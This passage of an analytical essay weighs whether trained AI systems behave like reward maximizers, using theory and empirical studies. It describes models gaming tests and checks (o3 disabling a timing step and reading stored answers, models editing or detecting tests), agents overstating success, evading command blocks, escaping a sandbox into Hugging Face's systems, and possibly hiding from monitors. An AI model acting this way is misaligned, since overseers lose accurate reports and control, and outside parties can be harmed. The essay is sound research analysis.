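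The argument therefore rules out inferring that a system wants reward just because training rewarded its behavior, but it doesn't rule out loophole-seeking. Suppose the robot once pushes some litter under a rug and the person, seeing a clean floor, presses the button. The same formula now makes the robot more likely to hide litter. The robot can acquire this habit without caring about the button or looking for a way to cheat.

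### Systems that don't look for the top score

Turner has a related objection to picturing an agent as a search for the plan an evaluator rates highest. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, he called maximizing an objective "an unnatural or improper frame" for the kind of AI people should want. In that frame, someone supplies a rule for ranking outcomes, and the AI searches all the outcomes it could bring about for the one that ranks first.

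Such a search favors plans that exploit the evaluator's mistakes, since a plan that completely fools the evaluator gets the highest rating. People rarely choose this way. Someone buying a birthday present thinks of a few things their friend might enjoy and picks one. They don't search all possible objects for the one they would rate highest as a present, which might be something very strange. This objection counts against treating the search as a general model of intelligence, but it doesn't apply to systems that do contain an evaluator and a search, such as chess programs.

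Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) compares learning human values to learning human faces. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future in which one perfect moment repeats forever. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. She posted eight generated portraits, without selecting the best, and all looked like ordinary people, though she had once seen a generated face made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, and she suspects that people forget boredom for the same reason when they write down their values from memory.

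This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine can't learn something so detailed, but it doesn't fully answer the argument about molecular smiley faces. A face generator produces a typical example of what it has learned, while a maximizer's top-scoring image needn't be typical. A program that searches the same learned knowledge for an extreme could produce monstrous faces, even if sampling from it gives normal ones.

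Grace also doubts that useful AI has to be much like a maximizer. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to make the house tidier. And if maximizers cause trouble whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to buy something else. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. This argument about customer demand is strongest for harms that fall on the buyer, and she accepts that companies may build more goal-directed systems than is good for everyone else.

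Language models are the most important case. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, point out that these systems learn mainly by imitating human text, so their aims in conversation are roughly human too. In one version of the paperclip story, an AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips can never be certain of its count, so it converts the solar system into machinery for recounting them. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine a language model doing this after fetching paperclips for a user. Models have become excellent reasoners without becoming maximizers, which the classic arguments gave no reason to expect.

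However, Salib and Goldstein warned that reinforcement learning might make language models' behaviour more alien again, after imitation had made it more human. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's r1, begin as imitators but then go through a second phase of training, in which they produce long chains of reasoning and are rewarded for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, for example in mathematics. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the training of AlphaZero, which mastered board games with strategies people sometimes find incomprehensible. Developers now routinely train their leading models this way, so the caveat matters more than it did in May 2025.

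### Why start with the ideal?

Yudkowsky has long defended studying agents that nobody could build. He advises asking how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before asking how to solve it with a real computer. His favourite example is chess, where Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a machine could play perfectly if it could follow every possible line of play to the end. No computer can do that, but the description made clear what a practical program had to approximate, and in 1997 a program beat the world champion. If we can't say how to make an agent safe even with unlimited computing power, we are still confused about what we want the agent to do, and slow computers aren't our main problem.

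*The Rocket Alignment Problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2018 dialogue, makes the case by analogy. It is set in a world where people want to fly to the Moon but haven't worked out the laws of motion and gravity. One speaker belongs to an institute that studies how fast a cannonball would have to go to circle the Earth forever. The other can't see the point, since nobody plans to reach the Moon with a cannon. The first speaker answers that people who don't understand the cannonball aren't ready to aim a rocket, and that the work is meant to make them less confused.

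This is a convincing defence of doing the research, and it explains why the lack of perfect maximizers in the real world doesn't refute the theorists. It gives less support to predictions about trained systems. We can learn about rockets from the cannonball because both obey the same laws, which engineers can extend to cover air and fuel. The analogy assumes that an ideal maximizer and a trained network have as much in common, but we don't know that they do.

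Defenders respond that stronger optimization brings real systems closer to the ideal. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalize partly because reinforcement learning researchers keep trying to bring trained systems closer to optimal behaviour. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) also use chess as an analogy. You can't predict a much stronger program's next move, but you can confidently predict that you will lose. Similarly, they argue, a very capable system's plans may be hard to predict, while some features of the result, such as the resources it gathers, become easier to foresee.

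This holds only if the system chooses its actions based on the score. The chess program does, so a faster computer makes it better at winning. A model that gets better at imitating a careful accountant becomes more like the accountant, which brings it no closer to being a maximizer. The score also has to stay fixed while the system improves, and developers often change a score when they see what it produces.

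For ideal maximizers to be evidence about trained systems, an agent must also behave more like the ideal maximizer as its score approaches the maximum. This condition can easily fail. In Arbital's cauldron story, an agent could come within 0.1% of the best possible score without ever building a helper.

Finally, the pressure towards consistency has to be strong enough to matter. Theorists often argue that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, and so to become more like a maximizer. Grace replies that this pressure has some finite strength, and that only observation can establish how fast it works and how far it would have to go to cause a disaster. It might not even make preferences more consistent. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. Noticing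 that it ranks oranges inconsistently against pears, it decides to value the two equally, but its preferences are still circular.

### The best of n tries

We can test how much depends on perfect search by replacing the maximizer with something cruder. Suppose a program makes n random attempts at a task, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't plan, and it has no idea how the scoring works. Suppose also that one attempt in 10,000 happens to hit on a loophole that scores higher than any honest solution. The program then ends up with the loophole whenever at least one attempt finds it, which has a probability of

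1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

The second column of the table gives the results. The other columns each change one assumption, again with invented numbers.

| Attempts (n) | Basic case | A checker removes 99% of loopholes first | Only 1 task in 100 has a loophole, but attempts at it find one 1% of the time | The loophole only ties with full marks, which 1 honest attempt in 10 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
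| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

In the basic case, a program that makes 100,000 blind attempts ends up with the loophole almost as surely as a perfect maximizer would, but with 100 attempts it hardly ever does. The result therefore holds without perfect search or planning, given enough attempts. Further theorems about ideal agents can't provide this kind of robustness analysis.

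The remaining columns show that the calculation still assumes nobody catches the loophole before the program makes its choice. It assumes the attempts are independent, so that each new one has a fresh chance of success. In the fourth column, the average rate is still one in 10,000, but the loopholes are concentrated in 1% of tasks, so extra attempts at the other 99% never find any. The calculation also assumes the loophole beats the best honest work. If the two only tie, and the program breaks ties at random, more attempts make no difference.

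The most important assumption is the rate of one in 10,000, which in a real system depends on what the system tends to try. Picking the best of n attempts can make an option at most n times as likely as it was in a single attempt. A loophole that turns up once in a billion attempts would therefore have at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of being picked from 100,000 attempts. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where two states are so hard to reach that an agent acting at random would almost certainly never find them. A system that can work out where a loophole must be isn't bound by this limit, so the calculation may underestimate the chance for clever planners. It also leaves out how much damage the loophole does, which could be minor or severe.

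Grace's face generator makes a single attempt, and so does a language model that only imitates people. If people rarely cheat at a task, a good imitation of them will rarely cheat either. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, makes many attempts and changes the rate of loophole use as it goes. At the original rate of one in 10,000, the loophole would turn up about 10 times in 100,000 attempts. If each appearance earned a reward that doubled the chance of the next one, 10 appearances would raise the rate to about one in 10. The trained system would then have about a one in 10 chance of using the loophole even in a single attempt.

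## What loopholes found by real AI systems add to the case

The calculation about the best of n tries depends on how often a real system tries a loophole, which we can learn only by observing real systems. Researchers call it reward hacking when a trained AI system seeks loopholes in its reward, test or grader. The standard example used to be a boat-racing program from 2016 that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. It had no general knowledge of races or of what its designers wanted, so it couldn't have known it was cheating.

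### A program that stopped the clock

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes systems with far more knowledge. METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software worked out the right answer, ran o3's program and timed it. o3 wrote a program that found the scorer's copy of the answer and returned it. The program also disabled a step that the scorer needed for its timing, so o3's program seemed to produce the right answer almost instantly.

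This is close to edge instantiation. The score rewarded speed, and a program that did none of the work was measured as almost infinitely fast.

When METR asked o3 whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered no 10 times out of 10, although on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. Loosemore had argued that a machine clever enough to understand its programmers' objections wouldn't carry on regardless. o3 is a partial counterexample, because it produced a plan that it could recognize as unwanted. But it gave that answer only when METR asked, so the judgment may not have affected its choice of plan.

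o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one large set of METR's tasks. On a second set, about AI research, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which works out at 30% or more, and on one of those tasks METR eventually found it in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the second set because it could see the whole scoring function, or because the tasks were harder. There may be another reason. The first set caps every score at 1, so a loophole there can only tie with a perfect honest solution.

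People who attempted the same tasks had a cash incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models do. They also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that.

METR then added different sentences to the instructions for one task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI (Rogero, 2026), reproduces the results. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original wording, 80% when the instructions added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when they asked for methods the designer had probably intended. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance, but neither request came close to stopping the cheating.

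### Tests that no honest program can pass

A clever solution is often hard to tell from a cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the instructions imply an answer of 2, but the altered test requires 3. They told models to prioritize the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any program that passes has broken the rules, and the pass rate measures how often models cheat.

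When OpenAI's GPT-5 had to repair a large piece of real software, it passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected answer was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9%.

Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned a special answer, or that counted how often the test had called it and returned a different answer the second time. GPT-5 once created an object that compared as equal to any piece of text.

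Unlike in METR's experiment, the prompt's wording made a large difference. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt but 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any flaw it found. Under the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues let models end the task by asking for a human. This option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. METR's request not to cheat may have failed because it gave o3 no alternative.

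### Measurements from 2026

METR usually summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

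| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Cheating was also common in a wider METR study of the leading companies' models in February and March 2026. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. On one hard programming task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR saying that agents cheated "in flagrant and elaborate ways that we believe humans would not consider".

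These are all tests, but Rogero also cites a study by the research group Transluce of real coding sessions. It found high rates of overstating success and weakening the processes meant to check the work, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during a hacking test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the test's answers.

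However, the newest report describes findings that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks (Cawley, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, 6 December 2026).

### How much an exploit confirms

A system may exploit a flaw because it searches for the highest score (the maximizer account) or because it repeats a trick that flawed tests rewarded during training (the habit account).

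Suppose the two accounts start out equally likely. The maximizer account gives an observed exploit a probability of 0.9, and the habit account gives it 0.8. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

P(maximizer, given the exploit) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The exploit has moved the probability by only three points, because both accounts expected it.

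On a third account, ordinary training leaves systems that almost never exploit loopholes, so the probability of the exploit might be 0.05. If all three accounts start at one in three, observing the exploit puts the maximizer account at 51%, the habit account at 46% and the third at 3%. This nearly rules out the third account but is very weak evidence about why trained systems exploit loopholes.

Each additional exploit of the same kind adds only a little evidence. Ten independent ones would raise the probability of the maximizer account over the habit account from 50% to about 76%. Real exploits are unlikely to be independent, though, since companies train their models in similar ways. A single observation with probability 0.8 under the maximizer account and 0.2 under the habit account would raise it more, from 50% to 80%.

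### Observations that separate the accounts

Closing a loophole should mostly stop a fixed habit, but not a maximizer.

Zhong and colleagues ran something like this experiment. When the Claude models cheated on contradictory tests, they edited the tests in more than 79% of cases. Suppose a model cheats on 50 tasks, 40 of them by editing tests, and the researchers then make the test files read-only. The model would still cheat on about 10 tasks if it had a fixed habit, or about 50 if it always found another way. Making the files read-only worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which fits the habit account better, although it didn't eliminate the other tricks.

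Rogero reports clearer cases of shifting. When developers of the Qwen models blocked certain commands for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, AI agents tried to get around the block with other commands. OpenAI's models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system, at first to pass messages to one another. Days after OpenAI patched the weaknesses, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system.

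These cases look like examples of the nearest unblocked strategy. But OpenAI kept training its models after the patch, so trial and error may have produced the new exploit without any model searching for it. A cleaner test would be to freeze a trained network, close the loophole, and see whether the network tries a neighbouring one on its very next attempt.

The maximizer account also predicts that exploits will become more extreme as systems become more capable. Rogero finds that exploits have become more sophisticated, but more capable systems do most things with more sophistication, including acting out of habit.

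The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, stronger models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Another benchmark in Rogero's survey found less cheating in more capable models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities have kept rising. If the December report is right, cheating has fallen during that rise.

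A fall in detected cheating is ambiguous too, because either better training or better concealment could cause it. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It warned that if later models seemed much better behaved, they might have learned to avoid detection. On Zhong and colleagues' harder tasks, AI monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating, so concealment needn't be very good to work.

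An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, comes closer to distinguishing between the accounts. Researchers trained o3 on statements about what users and developers want and what the grading program rewards, then tested what it did when these conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewards, and increasingly so as training went on. A system that had only learned a habit of using particular tricks wouldn't respond to new information about a grader. Training apparently pushed o3 towards seeking reward, though Turner points out that this needn't happen.

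Other evidence favours habit as the explanation. In many runs of one METR task, o3 wrote code to read answers that it wrongly treated as available. A well-informed maximizer would have no reason to do this, but a system that had found answers during training might well look for them again. METR suspected that the behaviour came from such training.

GPT-5's willingness to stop and ask for a human is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it maximizes passed tests. Including instruction-following in the score it maximizes could explain this behaviour, but a score chosen afterwards to fit the behaviour predicts very little.

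### The lesson of the chimps

Impressive behaviour has misled researchers before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares recent AI research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers collected such moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimp, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it, and that Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange.

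Summerfield and colleagues write about scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. Saying that an AI schemes is a stronger claim than saying that it hacks its reward, but several of their criticisms apply to both claims.

One weakness of this evidence is its reliance on anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

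Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing controls and loose definitions. They accept that o3 hacked at chess, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the chess study also defined hacking to include unexpected moves, which may have been just bad moves.

They are especially critical of contrived scenarios. In some studies, researchers tell a model to achieve a goal no matter what and also to shut down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another was better might waver in the same way, and nobody would consider it a threat to humanity.

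Zhong and colleagues' benchmark stands up fairly well to these complaints. It defines cheating in advance, counts it over hundreds of tasks and compares the results under different instructions. The tasks are artificial, but they don't force a model to cheat, because it can follow the instructions and fail the task.

The Hugging Face break-in is easier to challenge as evidence. It happened once, during a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off the model's usual safeguards. A news report quoted beneath Schneier and Raghavan's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* says that Anthropic later searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs.

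Defenders of the criticized research reply that a single violation refutes a company's claim that its model always follows certain rules. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can highlight a risk, but compare relying on them to judging a tennis player who has called one good serve out. Only repeated observation can show whether the player cheats or made a mistake. They concede that AI's abilities, unlike apes', are growing from month to month, and that this sometimes justifies publishing early.

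Critics also object to saying that models "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming", since a model can play many characters and may have no stable identity. Defenders answer that these words are appropriate because a character can have aims, and that the character users normally meet is the one whose safety matters most. Researchers who study reward hacking can avoid this argument more easily, because they can count altered tests without attributing any aim to the model.

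*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that many experiments are unrealistic and lack hypotheses, but still finds the behaviour concerning and looks for incidents outside the laboratory. Such incidents are more realistic evidence, but people report surprising failures more readily than ordinary successes, so a collection of them can't show how often the behaviour occurs either.

### The Genie coefficient

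*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, July 2026) describes how testers could measure the gap between what ordinary AI agents are asked to do in their work and what they do.

These failures can be divided into two kinds. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, takes a request literally and does something the user never intended. Asked to deal with spam calls, it changes the user's phone number. A "golem" genie delivers the right result but causes harm in the process. Asked for a concert ticket, it gets one by posing as millions of buyers and crowding out everyone else. Ordinary mistakes, such as fetching figures for the wrong quarter, don't count as either kind.

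Each task in the benchmark would contain a tempting shortcut that a reasonable person would reject, and human judges would decide what counts as reasonable. Some tasks would have no honest solution, and others would repeat a request in different contexts that call for different actions. The agents would work in sealed copies of real systems, with real tools they could misuse. Testers would run the same model with different amounts of freedom to find out which limits prevent misbehavior.

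Schneier and Raghavan want the score to reflect an agent's worst behaviour and the harm it would cause. They don't give a formula, and the choice of formula could change which agent scores worse. Suppose one agent takes ten bad shortcuts over 1,000 tasks, costing $5 each, and another takes only one, costing $10,000. The first agent is ten times worse if the score counts shortcuts, but the second is 200 times worse if the score adds up their costs.

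EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) objects that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared, and that the deeper problem is giving agents too much authority, since nobody gives a friend their bank password when asking for coffee. The critic would test whether an agent asks for approval before taking consequential actions the user hasn't authorized. This is easier to check than whether an action was reasonable, but, as the critic admits, someone still has to separate consequential decisions from harmless ones. Schneier and Raghavan's proposal is also closer to this one than the criticism suggests, since they already want to vary how much freedom each agent has.

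One reader also pointed out that AI systems may be able to tell when they are being tested, and METR did observe GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Another doubted that anyone could build a realistic test that stayed sealed, citing the Hugging Face break-in. A third saw an irony in asking companies to compete on the score, since that means giving one system a goal in order to stop another from pursuing its own too aggressively.

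That last objection makes the coefficient itself a proxy objective. Schneier and Raghavan foresaw that an agent could get a perfect score by refusing every task or asking endless questions, so they say testers shouldn't measure genie behaviour in isolation. Companies might find other loopholes, for example by training agents on tasks that resemble the benchmark. Keeping some tasks secret and replacing them often would help.

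### Which claims real cases support

For reward hacking, real cases now establish the first three of the five claims that someone worried about the coffee robot might make, so we no longer need a genie or a paperclip maximizer to show them. The idea is consistent, engineers can build systems that reward hack, and companies' training methods produce such systems by accident.

The fourth claim, that training usually produces the behaviour unless someone takes special care, has support only for certain kinds of work. On hard programming tasks with exploitable tests, models from several companies have cheated often, even though the companies have commercial reasons to prevent it. But o3's rate ranged from 0.7% on one set of tasks to 100% on a single task, and GPT-5's from 1% to 92% depending on the prompt, so any claim about how likely cheating is has to specify the task and the instructions.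 Nearly all of these rates also come from software, so they don't establish Arbital's claim about most of the goals people might try to formalize.

The record does not directly support the fifth claim, catastrophe. In 2025 METR described the cheating it had seen as relatively benign. The Hugging Face break-in was considerably worse because it harmed an outside company, but the models were apparently trying to get test answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months before the break-in, says that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits on hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.
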